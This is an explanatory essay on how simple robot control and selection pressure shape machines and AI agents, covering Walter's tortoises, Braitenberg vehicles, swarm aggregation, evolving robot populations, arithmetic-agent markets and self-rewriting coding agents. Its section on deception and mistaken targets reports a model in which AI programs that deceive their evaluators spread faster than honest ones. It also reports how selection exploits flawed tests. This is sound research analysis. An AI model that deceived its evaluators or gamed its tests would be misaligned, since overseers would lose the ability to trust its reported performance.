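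Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* uses Walter's unpublished notes to explain the tortoise's circuit. The sensor always pointed the same way as the driving wheel. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning both while the drive motor ran at half speed, so the tortoise moved in loops and scanned the room. A moderate light switched the steering off and the drive to full speed. The tortoise then ran roughly towards the light until it drifted off course, lost the light and started scanning again. Each correction pointed it more directly at the light. A very bright light switched the steering back on, so the tortoise veered away before it reached the lamp.

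When the tortoise's shell hit something, a switch fed the output of the second tube back into the first. The circuit then oscillated about once a second, and the tortoise butted and turned until it was free. It could not respond to light during this time, which helped it reach the light because it cleared the obstacle first. Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* compares these reactions to bacterial "intelligence". The comparison is fair, since *E. coli* also reaches food by repeatedly correcting its course, without a map.

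Walter also designed the tortoises to recharge themselves. A hutch contained a charger and a bright lamp, and the lamp repelled a tortoise with a full battery. As the battery ran down, the tubes amplified less, so the tortoise came closer before it turned away. A lamp looks four times as bright from half the distance, so if amplification fell to a quarter, a tortoise that used to turn away at 40 centimetres would turn away at 20. Once its battery was low enough, the tortoise would enter the hutch, charge and leave again.

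This is an elegant way to make a low battery act like hunger, but Holland found no record that the full recharging cycle ever worked. Walter admitted that most tortoises, left to themselves, would "perish by the wayside". The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch never had a charger.

Some of Walter's other claims also need caution. Walter described a tortoise that flickered and jigged in front of a mirror because seeing its own headlamp switched the headlamp off. He suggested that a biologist might call this self-recognition if an animal did it. Holland points out that in the surviving photograph, the tortoise Elsie carries a candle much brighter than the headlamp. Elsie seems to be approaching the candle's reflection and bumping into the glass.

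### Two sensors and two motors

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg simplified the idea further in the 1984 book *Vehicles*. One of the book's imaginary vehicles has a left and a right light sensor at the front and two wheels, each with its own motor. A wire connects each sensor to one motor.

Suppose a light shines from ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 6 and the right one 4. If each wheel turns at a speed equal to the reading it receives, in centimetres per second, crossed wires give the right wheel a speed of 6 and the left wheel 4. The vehicle's motion is then

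forward speed = (right + left)/2

turning rate = (right − left)/distance between the wheels

The vehicle, with wheels 10 centimetres apart, moves at 5 centimetres per second and turns left by about 11 degrees per second. Once it faces the light, the readings match and it drives straight ahead, speeding up as the light gets brighter. Uncrossed wires make it turn away from the light. The designer can also make light slow the wheels down, for example by setting each speed to 10 minus the reading.

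| Wires | Effect of light on wheels | Left wheel | Right wheel | Behaviour |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Crossed | Speeds them up | 4 | 6 | Turns towards the light and rams it |
| Uncrossed | Speeds them up | 6 | 4 | Turns away and slows down in the dark |
| Uncrossed | Slows them down | 4 | 6 | Turns towards the light and stops near it |
| Crossed | Slows them down | 6 | 4 | Turns away and speeds up in the dark |

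Braitenberg gave these patterns names such as "aggression", "fear" and "love", partly to warn that someone who sees only the behaviour will tend to guess at a more complicated mechanism than two wires. For the same reason, an animal's useful behaviour is weak evidence of its intelligence until an experiment rules out an equally simple mechanism.

### Control without a central model

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks used similar principles to build robots that could wander through ordinary offices. At the time, most AI researchers expected a robot to build a model of the room, plan a route and carry out the plan. *Intelligence without representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots with no central system, in which each layer of control connects perception directly to action. The designer gets a simple layer working first, then adds others on top.

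In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) explains the approach with an imaginary insect that eats sugar and has slow predators. The insect has separate modules for wandering, feeding, running away and stopping short. Each responds to its own signal, and fixed connections give some modules priority over others. If something looms while the insect is feeding, the module for stopping short overrides the rest. The insect seems to choose between goals, although no part of it compares them.

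Kirsh agreed that this could go surprisingly far. A person doing a jigsaw puzzle may need little planning, because the pieces on the table show what to do next. But Kirsh argued that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do. Having a concept of red means being able to notice that an apple and a pot of paint share a property, and to consider whether something else might have it too. Concepts also let us recognise a person we met last week, take advice or imagine what would happen if we acted differently. Kirsh doubted that adding layers to an artificial insect would produce these abilities. Kirsh also did not accept that conceptual thought is too slow for everyday action, since speakers choose among dozens of words in a fraction of a second.

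Brooks's paper appeared just before Kirsh's in the same journal volume and contains the main reply. Perception and movement took far longer to evolve than reasoning, so Brooks thought they were the harder problem and that reasoning would be easier to understand once researchers had solved it. Jordanous (2020) notes that Brooks wanted the evolution of human intelligence to guide AI research. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) adds that the design of computers had strongly influenced how researchers modelled thought, but that biological intelligence is completely different.

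The reply gives a good reason to study insects first, but not much reason to think that insect-like control will be enough later. A robot that reacts only to what it senses now needs a memory, a map or a helper to fetch a tool from another room, unless something in view leads it there. Kirsh was right about tasks like this, but many animals and machines can last a long time without facing one.

### Gathering without memory or arithmetic

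In 2014 Gauci, Chen and colleagues, in *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, took this minimalism close to its limit. They wanted scattered robots to gather in one place. Earlier methods had required robots to measure distances, estimate the size of groups or do calculations. Gauci and colleagues gave each robot a single sensor that reports only whether another robot is straight ahead. The robots could store nothing while running, and each followed the same rule, where 1 is full speed forwards and −1 is full speed backwards:

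- If no robot is in view, set the left wheel to −0.7 and the right wheel to −1.
- If a robot is in view, set the left wheel to 1 and the right wheel to −1.

The experimenters used e-pucks, two-wheeled robots about 7 centimetres across. An e-puck that sees no other robot drives backwards around a circle with a radius of 14.45 centimetres, completing a lap in about eight seconds. When it sees another robot, it spins on the spot until that robot is out of sight, then starts a new circle. The spin moves the centre of the circle closer to the other robot.

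If the other robot stays still, one sighting changes the distance d between it and the centre of the circle to d′, where

d′² = d² − 4Rr

R is the radius of the circle and r is the radius of the stationary robot. For two e-pucks, 4Rr is about 214 square centimetres. From a metre away, one sighting brings the centre about 1 centimetre closer, and from 30 centimetres away, almost 4 centimetres closer. The robots touch after about 45 sightings, or roughly six minutes, without the moving robot ever measuring the distance.

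In 30 trials with 40 physical e-puck robots, the rule gathered 98.6% of the robots into one cluster. It also gathered 1,000 robots in simulations. The University of Sheffield's *Clustering objects with robots that do not compute* reports that five robots using a related rule brought 86.5% of 20 objects into one cluster within ten minutes.

However, Daymude, Harasha and colleagues proved in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (2021) that four or more robots following the rule can get stuck. If two robots stand back to back and see nobody, each tries to reverse and blocks the other. Several such pairs can stay apart forever. Real e-pucks slip a little when they push, which frees them. In simulations, the rule still worked when up to about 5% of sensor readings were wrong, but much larger errors stopped the robots from gathering in time.

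Steinberg and Solovey (2025) showed in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* that no choice of wheel speeds guarantees that these robots will gather. Each robot can stand still, spin, or drive forwards or backwards, either straight or in a curve. That makes six kinds of movement for each of the two sensor readings, or 36 combinations. For every combination, they found a starting arrangement from which some group never gathers. For example, if the robots drive forwards whenever they see one another, pairs that touch face to face will stay where they are.

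Steinberg and Solovey also found a gap in Gauci and colleagues' proof that two robots always meet. Two robots can follow each other around the same circle without either coming into the other's view. In 10,000 simulated starts with two robots, the 2014 rule failed 4.24% of the time. Under a different rule, a robot spins until it sees the other and then drives straight. This rule succeeded every time, and Steinberg and Solovey proved that it always will for two robots.

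A guarantee matters to an engineer when even one failure is unacceptable. A rule that works 95% of the time can still spread by natural selection if the alternatives use more energy. The robots' rule, however, came from Gauci and colleagues, who searched systematically through the possible wheel speeds. The robots needed little computation partly because people had done a lot of it beforehand.

### Machines designed to keep going

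A gathering robot is useful only while its batteries last. In the 1990s the physicists Brosl Hasslacher and Mark Tilden built robots they called "living machines", designed first of all to keep running. Tilden had tried programming robots with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots to protect and obey people, and found the results "wimpy". His replacement rules required a robot to protect itself, get power and look for better sources of power.

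Many of these machines ran on sunlight and had no microprocessor. A typical walking machine had a ring of simple circuits, each passing an electrical pulse to the next after a short delay. The pulses drove the leg motors in turn. When a leg met an obstacle, the extra load on its motor changed the timing, so the gait changed without any program that recognised obstacles. A long working life is plausible because there was no software to crash, but a fair test would run such machines alongside computer-controlled ones for years and count how many of each still worked.

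SlothBot, which Magnus Egerstedt and colleagues developed at Georgia Tech, uses more computation to pursue the same aim. It hangs from a cable and began monitoring conditions at the Atlanta Botanical Garden in 2020. It moves slowly, and only when it needs to take a measurement or find sunlight for its solar panels. Egerstedt's approach, called robot ecology, treats survival as a limit on what a robot may do and then looks for the action within that limit that uses the least effort. A simple limit of this kind is

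rate of change of charge ≥ −a × (charge − reserve)

Suppose the reserve is 20% of a full battery and a is 0.1 per hour. At 60% charge, the robot may lose up to 4 percentage points an hour. At 30% it may lose only 1, and at 20% it must not lose any. The robot therefore becomes more cautious as its battery runs down, much as Walter's tortoises were supposed to. The rule could still fail if the panels collect too little energy, as in an unusually cloudy month.

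The best amount of movement or computation for a robot depends on its job and the energy available, as it does for a grouse that lives on twigs. SlothBot's slowness suits measuring temperature in a garden for months, but it would suit a delivery robot very poorly.

### Programs that spread when robots meet

Hasslacher, Tilden and Egerstedt designed their robots directly for survival. In *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues instead used a method called mEDEA, in which control programs compete to spread through a group of robots. Each robot carries a "genome", a list of numbers that sets the connections of a small neural network. The robot constantly transmits its genome over a short distance and stores any that it receives. At the end of a fixed lifetime, it deletes its own genome, picks one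 of the received ones at random, changes it slightly and starts again. If it has received none, it stays still and waits for one.

Nobody scores the robots, yet selection occurs because genomes that reach more robots tend to make up more of the next generation.

Bredeche and colleagues first simulated 100 robots that did not need energy. These evolved to avoid obstacles but explored little. After 75 generations, the experimenters made energy scarce. A full battery lasted one lifetime, and a robot had to collect four food items to replace what it used. Many robots stopped at first, and in 3 of 100 runs all of them did. In the other runs the population recovered, and its robots travelled long distances and sometimes headed for food they detected. On average they collected only about as much energy as they used. Collecting more would have left less time for meeting other robots.

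Another experiment added a "sun" that gave no energy or any other direct benefit. In 59% of the runs the researchers examined, the robots evolved to gather near it, because a visible landmark is a good place to meet. Real e-pucks did the same in trials with up to 20 robots, and when someone moved the sun to the other end of the arena, most of them followed. Survival alone had produced sensible behaviour, including some that nobody had specified, but that behaviour was useful only for the genomes' own survival.

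In *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014), Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben tested what happens when people also reward robots for a task. They simulated 100 robots in an arena with 150 green and 150 red pucks. A robot collected a puck by driving over it, and a new one appeared elsewhere. At the end of its active life, each robot stopped and received genomes from passing robots. In one version, it then chose among them at random, as in mEDEA. In the other, it favoured genomes from robots that had collected more pucks. The experimenters ran each version 64 times.

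Under random choice, robots collected few pucks, and only by accident as they moved around. With the reward, they collected far more, and the number was still rising slowly at the end. The reward did not make them worse at spreading their genomes, as transmissions levelled off at about 40 per 1,000 time steps in both versions. The robots could improve at the task without harming their survival, partly because moving around helped with both.

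The robots became more useful even though their neural networks stayed the same size and they didn't learn during their lives. Saying that they became generally more intelligent would be an overstatement. People specified a result and got more of it through breeder selection.

In a further experiment, the simulator slowed robots that collected both colours of puck, and most populations came to collect almost only one. Haasdijk and colleagues reduced this problem by making the rarer colour count for more. For example, if the genomes a robot had received came with puck counts totalling three times as many green as red, each red puck counted three times as much as a green one. When the pressure to specialise was very strong, populations still failed to keep collecting both colours.

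Selecting for survival alone may not be the best way to make robots survive. *A Closer Look at Adaptation Mechanisms in Simulated Environment-Driven Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* reports that adding an explicit measure of relative fitness to mEDEA helped simulated swarms maintain their energy for longer.

### Robot vacuum cleaners and the pull of the market

Robot vacuum cleaners are a well-known example of simple control being replaced by more complex control. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which launched the Roomba in 2002. Early models had no map, so they spiralled, followed walls and turned in a new direction after hitting something. Millions of people bought them.

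A robot that moves at random will eventually clean a floor. If its passes fall at random, the share of the floor it misses is about e^(−k) after it has swept an area k times the size of the floor. It misses 37% after sweeping an area equal to the whole floor, and 5% after sweeping three times that area. A robot with a perfect map could cover everything in one pass. It could also return to its charger, resume where it stopped or clean only the kitchen.

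Neato began selling a vacuum cleaner with laser mapping in 2010, and iRobot added camera-based mapping in 2015. Mapping later spread to much cheaper models. In the break-even rule for learning, cheaper sensors and processors lowered c, while customers who wanted faster and more predictable cleaning raised b. A design that had worked well for years became less competitive because a more capable one became affordable. Even with mapping, iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after years of strong competition.

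In December 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan described swimming robots smaller than a grain of salt, each with a tiny computer, temperature sensors and solar cells. The computer has to run on about 75 billionths of a watt, so it can hold only a very short program. Robots this small don't have enough power for elaborate control, even if it would be useful.

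At the other extreme, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics in 2025, a large model that turns camera images and spoken instructions into movements. In January 2026 Boston Dynamics said it would work with Google DeepMind to put such models into its humanoid robot, Atlas. A robot that can find an unfamiliar object from a description is doing the kind of task that Kirsh thought required concepts. People are paying for that ability because they want robots to do many jobs in places built for humans.

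### Who keeps the robots going

Bacteria persist by finding their own energy, repairing themselves and dividing, whereas people charge most robots, replace their worn parts and build more of them. A robot's survival is therefore weak evidence of its competence.

Suppose a company has 100 robots and 2% of those still working break down each month. After three years, about 48 will be working if none are repaired, and nearly all 100 will be if repairs are prompt. The control program is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the repairs. A company may also scrap a very competent robot because its parts are too expensive, or keep a poor one because people have grown fond of it.

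Walter's tortoises have lasted in this second way. The University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises* describes how Holland restored a surviving tortoise in the 1990s. Because it was too fragile for long experiments, a project to build two replicas began in 1995. Bunny Warren, who had designed the 1951 batch, supplied old records and spare parts, including transparent shells. The design thus persisted for more than half a century and led to later machines, although a tortoise could not reliably charge its own battery.

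Xenobots are robots made from small clusters of living frog cells that can move around a dish. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) argues that the xenobot system includes the experimenters, the AI tools that help design xenobots and the robotic equipment used to explore new designs. On this view, much of the intelligence that helps a xenobot persist lies outside it.

A robot usually contributes much less to its own upkeep than even a dependent organism does, and nothing to its own manufacture. The parasite *Sacculina* needs a crab, but it has to get into the crab itself. Farm pigs need farmers, but they digest their own food, heal their own wounds and bear their own young.

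The amount of help a robot needs is therefore a better measure of its competence than how long it lasts. Bredeche and colleagues aim to keep outside intervention low. Their energy simulation automatically refilled robots that had stopped. In the trials with real e-pucks, any robot that had been idle for five generations restarted with a random genome. The robots needed restarts mostly in the early generations, which is good evidence that the later programs could keep spreading by themselves. Even so, the main trials lasted only 30 to 45 minutes, depending on how quickly the robots used up their batteries.

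## Models and experiments that put AI systems under selection

AI programs depend on people even more than robots do, because people supply the computers they run on and decide which versions to copy. Researchers have recently begun to model and test the effects of this kind of selection. Before that, people discussing AI cited evolution mainly as evidence that humans could build intelligent machines.

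### Evolution as an argument for machine intelligence

In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly long before people managed it, and animals had likewise shown that matter could be intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers later put the argument in steps: evolution, a mechanical process, produced human intelligence, so people can probably produce it too before long.

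Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument that engineers can create intelligence because evolution did. The argument from problem difficulty is that if a blind process produced intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will solve it by some method. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers could run evolution itself on fast computers until intelligence appeared.

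They estimated how much computing the evolutionary method would need. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they raised to 10²⁵ to cover other animals. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, so a computer that replayed their history in one year would have to run about a billion times faster than life. A very simple model of a neuron takes 1,000 operations per second, which gives

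10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × 1,000 = 10³⁷ operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom gave a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the model of a neuron was, although their inputs seem to put the lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were then improving tenfold every 6.7 years, and at that rate it would take about 140 years to reach 10³⁷.

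The true requirement could be far lower, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Much of the selection acted on other traits, such as immune systems, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. An engineer could avoid this waste and set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The estimate was too uncertain to settle the matter, since a saving of 25 orders would reduce 10³⁷ to 10¹², which computers could already do in 2012, while a saving of 5 would leave the requirement far out of reach.

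Both arguments are now mainly of historical interest, because engineers built capable AI without replaying evolution. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that most AI systems have fixed architectures that people designed, building on decades of earlier designs. Engineers then train these networks on vast amounts of human writing, adjusting the connections little by little to reduce errors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes one result, which OpenAI announced in September 2026. OpenAI said that about 10,000 of its AI agents had produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time under smooth outside forces. According to OpenAI, the agents reached the solution in about 88 hours, then spent another 17 writing it out and verifying it in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

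Achievements like this answer Moravec's question much better than a count of insect neurons does. They do not show that evolutionary search would have worked, since nobody evolved these systems from scratch. Engineers also trained them on human writing, so they started from the products of brains that had already evolved.

### Observer bias

Shulman and Bostrom's other objection still applies to any argument from human evolution. A species that asks how intelligence evolved must already be intelligent. Suppose intelligence evolves on most planets with life in one universe, but on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in another. In both universes, everyone who investigates will find that their ancestors evolved intelligence. Our existence therefore seems poor evidence that evolving intelligence is easy.

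Philosophers disagree about whether your existence is evidence for one universe over the other. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is a reason to favour theories on which many observers exist. Someone who initially thought the two universes equally likely would then consider the first about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the second, and hardly any fossil or experiment could change their mind. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a strong conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so your existence supports neither universe over the other.

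On the self-sampling view, traits that human ancestors did not need provide better evidence. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1% or all of the planets with observers, and both possibilities seem equally likely. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first, because we would be here whether or not bats could echolocate. The intelligence of crows and octopuses is similar evidence. But they and humans share an ancestor that already had a nervous system, and the evolution leading to that ancestor could still have required extraordinary luck.

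The timing of human evolution is also evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. If intelligence requires n very unlikely steps in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth should be habitable for about 5.5 billion years, of which roughly 1.1 billion remain. With seven such steps, (4.4/5.5)⁷, or 21%, of similar planets where intelligence evolves would reach it as early as Earth did. With 50 steps, only about one in 70,000 would. The timing is therefore strong evidence against a long series of very unlikely steps, but it is consistent with a few, however unlikely each one was.

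Observer bias also weakens any inference from the human lineage to a general trend. Humans would find increasingly intelligent ancestors in their own lineage even if intelligence had stayed the same in almost every other one.

### Self-designing AI on a branching tree

Harris asks what selection would do to AI systems that design their own successors. In biology, mutations are mostly small and random, and a later mutation can undo an earlier one. A program might instead design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore treats the possible designs as a tree that keeps branching and never returns to an earlier point. Each program's code determines how likely it is to propose each possible successor. A program's fitness is the amount of computing resources that people allocate to its descendants.

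A program's own fitness matters less in the long run than the fitness of the programs that follow from it. If f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on are the average fitnesses of successive generations of a lineage, then

size after t generations = f₀ × f₁ × … × fₜ₋₁

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its successors have a fitness of 1. Program B and all its successors have a fitness of 1.5. A's lineage triples and then stays the same size, so B's lineage overtakes it by the third generation. Harris calls a lineage's average growth factor per generation over the very long run its lineage exponent. A lineage with a lower exponent than the whole population's eventually becomes a negligible share of the population.

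Fitness need not rise in this model. If every program can design only one successor, and that successor is always slightly worse, fitness falls forever and there is no better program to select. Harris points out that an AI could have a reason to design a worse successor, since a temporary loss could be a necessary step towards a later gain.

Harris proves that fitness will rise to a maximum if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies. Locking lets a good design survive even if the program usually produces worse ones. For example, suppose a program with a fitness of 2 makes locked copies 10% of the time, and the rest of its successors have a fitness of 1. The locked copies are 10% of the next generation, but they double each time while the others only replace themselves,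 so they make up 64% of the fifth generation and 99% of the eleventh.

The maximum in this theorem is the highest fitness that can be reached from the first program by successive redesign, which may be well below the best possible fitness. Almost the whole population also ends up as locked copies, which no longer redesign themselves. This outcome is closer to the long plateaus in Tierra than to the endless improvement many people expect from self-designing AI.

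Without an upper limit, locking guarantees much less. A new program can be so successful that its descendants far outnumber the earlier locked copies, even if most of those descendants are useless. Average fitness then reaches ever higher values from time to time, but a large share of programs may have very low fitness.

None of this requires intelligence to increase. If people gave the most computing power to the cheapest programs, the same theorem would predict a population of very cheap programs.

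### Deception and mistaken targets

Harris also considers programs that can gain resources by deceiving the people who evaluate them. Suppose a program can gain up to 10 units of resources from real capability and up to 3 more from deception. The most capable honest program has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable program that gains all 3 units from deception has a fitness of 13. If both copy themselves exactly and start out equally common, the deceptive program outnumbers the honest one by about 14 to 1 after ten generations. Under the conditions of the theorem, average fitness approaches 13, so capability and deception must both approach their maximums.

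The result depends on capability and deception being independent. Harris assumes that their contributions to fitness add up, and that deceptive programs are neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. If deception used resources that capability needed, or if evaluators cut off the programs they caught, the fittest program might be an honest one. The model therefore shows what happens if deception increases fitness, but does not estimate how often it will.

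Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined tasks, without human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

A flawed test can do harm even if no program is deceptive. In Lo and Zhao's model, each individual chooses between two actions, and only one of them pays off in each generation. If the first action pays off 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest when 60% of its members choose it. If a share f choose it instead, the growth lost per generation is

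0.6 × ln(0.6/f) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/(1 − f))

The researchers simulated a population after a change in conditions. Before the change, the best share had been 40%, and only one individual in 10,000 already had the new best behaviour. Natural selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the loss. When individuals could also learn and pass on what they had learned, closing a tenth of the gap per generation, it took 22 generations. When they also generated one random improvement per generation before learning, it took about 6, and with ten improvements to choose from, about 4.

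This extra speed is harmful if the evaluator has the wrong target. Suppose the evaluator rewards lineages for approaching 80%. A lineage that starts at 40% passes the best value and continues toward 80%. Its loss ends up at about 0.105 per generation, compared with 0.081 before it adapted, although its score rises throughout. Trying more variants only moves it toward 80% faster. Natural selection can still correct the mistake if another lineage has kept the right behaviour and real results affect how many copies each leaves, but Lo and Zhao show that this is very slow when the target is only slightly wrong.

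### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection on real AI agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Every agent used the same large language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task. Each population had 20 agents and ran for 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

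Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, they paid no fines but paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The experimenters replaced it by choosing one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having the same model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

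The agents had no memory and got no feedback. Neither they nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rules, so no agent could plan to exploit them. A third, neutral condition had no payments, and in each round the experimenters replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of other random agents. They ran each condition ten times, and the table gives the averages.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
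|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain much of this. In the accuracy market, an agent breaks even if it is right 80% of the time. An agent that is right 37% of the time loses an average of 215 units per round and goes bankrupt in about five rounds. Once most agents are right more than 80% of the time, few go bankrupt and selection nearly stops. In the token market, an agent must use fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit, and the average agent was still losing 60 units in the last round. Selection pressure there stayed high, with about two agents going bankrupt per round, compared with 0.74 in the accuracy market. In eight of the ten token market runs, the whole final population descended from one founder.

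The prompts that had spread by the late stages of the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator".

The rise of 29 percentage points in the neutral condition was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, but it is large, and ten runs are too few to rule out a real effect. The model may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, which would improve accuracy without selection. In terms of the Price equation, the average change from parent to offspring may have been positive, whereas mutation in animals usually does damage.

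Accuracy in the last round was significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, and significantly lower in the token market, so selection affected accuracy in both markets. Some of the rise from 37% to 94% may still have come from the rewriting. Token use in the accuracy market was higher, but not clearly different from the neutral condition's.

### Correlated traits

The most important result is that accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though accuracy had no price there. It fell because accuracy is correlated with token use, with a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so selection did not create it. The model solves long multiplications by writing out the steps, and each step uses tokens. A prompt that forbids the steps saves money but makes mistakes more likely.

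Guppies bred only for larger brains also had smaller guts. An AI developer who selects for one trait may likewise change others without noticing, especially if nobody measures them.

The break-even rule for learning predicts when the silent agents would lose. Suppose a market charged one unit per token and also fined wrong answers. Compared with the average agent at the end of the token market, the average agent at the end of the accuracy market is right 84 percentage points more often and uses 283 more tokens. It therefore does better if

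0.84 × fine > 283

That requires a fine of more than about 337 units. The token market had no fine, so the silent agents won. This calculation treats the two averages as fixed, and a market with both prices might produce a third kind of agent. But the calculation suggests that careful work survives only if customers check the answers and the fine for mistakes is large enough.

The underlying model never changed, so an agent with 94% accuracy and one with 10% had the same ability to do arithmetic. Replacing the second agent's prompt would probably have restored its accuracy. The experiment therefore shows selection on how well the agents performed, not on their underlying ability. It used only one model and one kind of problem, and the agents could not trade or communicate.

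### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which also kept its underlying model fixed but let selection change much more than a prompt. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Proving this is impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

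The experiment started with one coding agent, a language model with a small amount of code that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chose a parent from an archive of agents. The parent examined records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code. The resulting agent then took a coding test, and it joined the archive if it ran properly and could still edit code. Agents with high scores or few offspring were more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive had some chance of being chosen.

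Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents developed better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a way to review their own work.

The archive was important to this success. A version that always built on its latest agent did worse than the full system. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a "greedy" version reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench. An agent with a mediocre score can contain a feature that becomes useful later, much as a harmful mutation in Avida once helped lead to its hardest logic function.

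Later systems choose parents differently and learn from different information. The Huxley–Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its whole branch of descendants performs, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Suppose one agent solves 60% of its tasks but its descendants average 40%, while another solves 50% and its descendants average 65%. The system would usually choose the second as a parent. This is close to Harris's point that a program's long-run success depends on its lineage.

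In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents more evidence to learn from. An agent can compare its own attempts at different tasks to find a recurring weakness, or take a task it failed and study how an agent from another lineage attempted it. Harris's tree does not allow such borrowing between branches. When Liu and colleagues removed the borrowing, the final score on Polyglot dropped from 93.2% to 74.6%.

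The table also includes the Self-Improving Coding Agent from 2025, whose scores come from *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). The systems used different models and sets of tasks, so most rows can't be compared. The Huxley and Mendel rows can be, because Liu and colleagues started both systems from the same agents and gave them the same number of tests.

| System | Test | First score | Final score |
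|---|---|---:|---:|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | SWE-bench, random subset | 17% | 53% |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |

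These gains came from breeder selection combined with deliberate redesign. A language model proposed each change in response to a failure, so the changes were not random mutations. People chose the tests and wrote the rules for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems, including one called Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

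### How far the gains carry over

In all these experiments, selection improved whatever led to more copying: accuracy in one market, brevity in the other, and test scores in the coding systems. For the coding systems, we can check whether higher scores also meant greater ability on other problems.

Part of a rise in score can be luck. Testing an agent is expensive, so these systems often use small samples. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that evolved its Polyglot agents on only ten tasks. An agent that can solve half of all such tasks has a 17% chance of solving at least seven out of ten, so a system that picks the highest scorers will pick some that were only lucky. The Mendel system's lead over the Huxley system on SWE-bench is only three tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance. The Mendel system's rise on Polyglot is far too large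 to be chance, and its agent did about equally well on the full set of 225 tasks.

Liu and colleagues also tested agents that had evolved on Polyglot on two other sets of software problems. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses harder problems, the starting agent scored 16.7%, the Mendel agent 26.7% and the Huxley agent 13.3%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the scores were 41.7%, 55.0% and 43.3%, in the same order. The Huxley agent had gained 27 percentage points on Polyglot, the test used for selection, but almost nothing on the other two. The Mendel agent improved on both, though by much less than the 42 points it had gained on Polyglot.

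The improvements also worked with other models. When Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the Mendel code that had evolved on SWE-bench, it scored 75%, up from 45% with the starting code. This is good evidence of a gain in capability. A system with better tools can solve more problems, even if its language model is no more intelligent than before. But all these problems involve software, and Liu and colleagues make no claim about other kinds of work.

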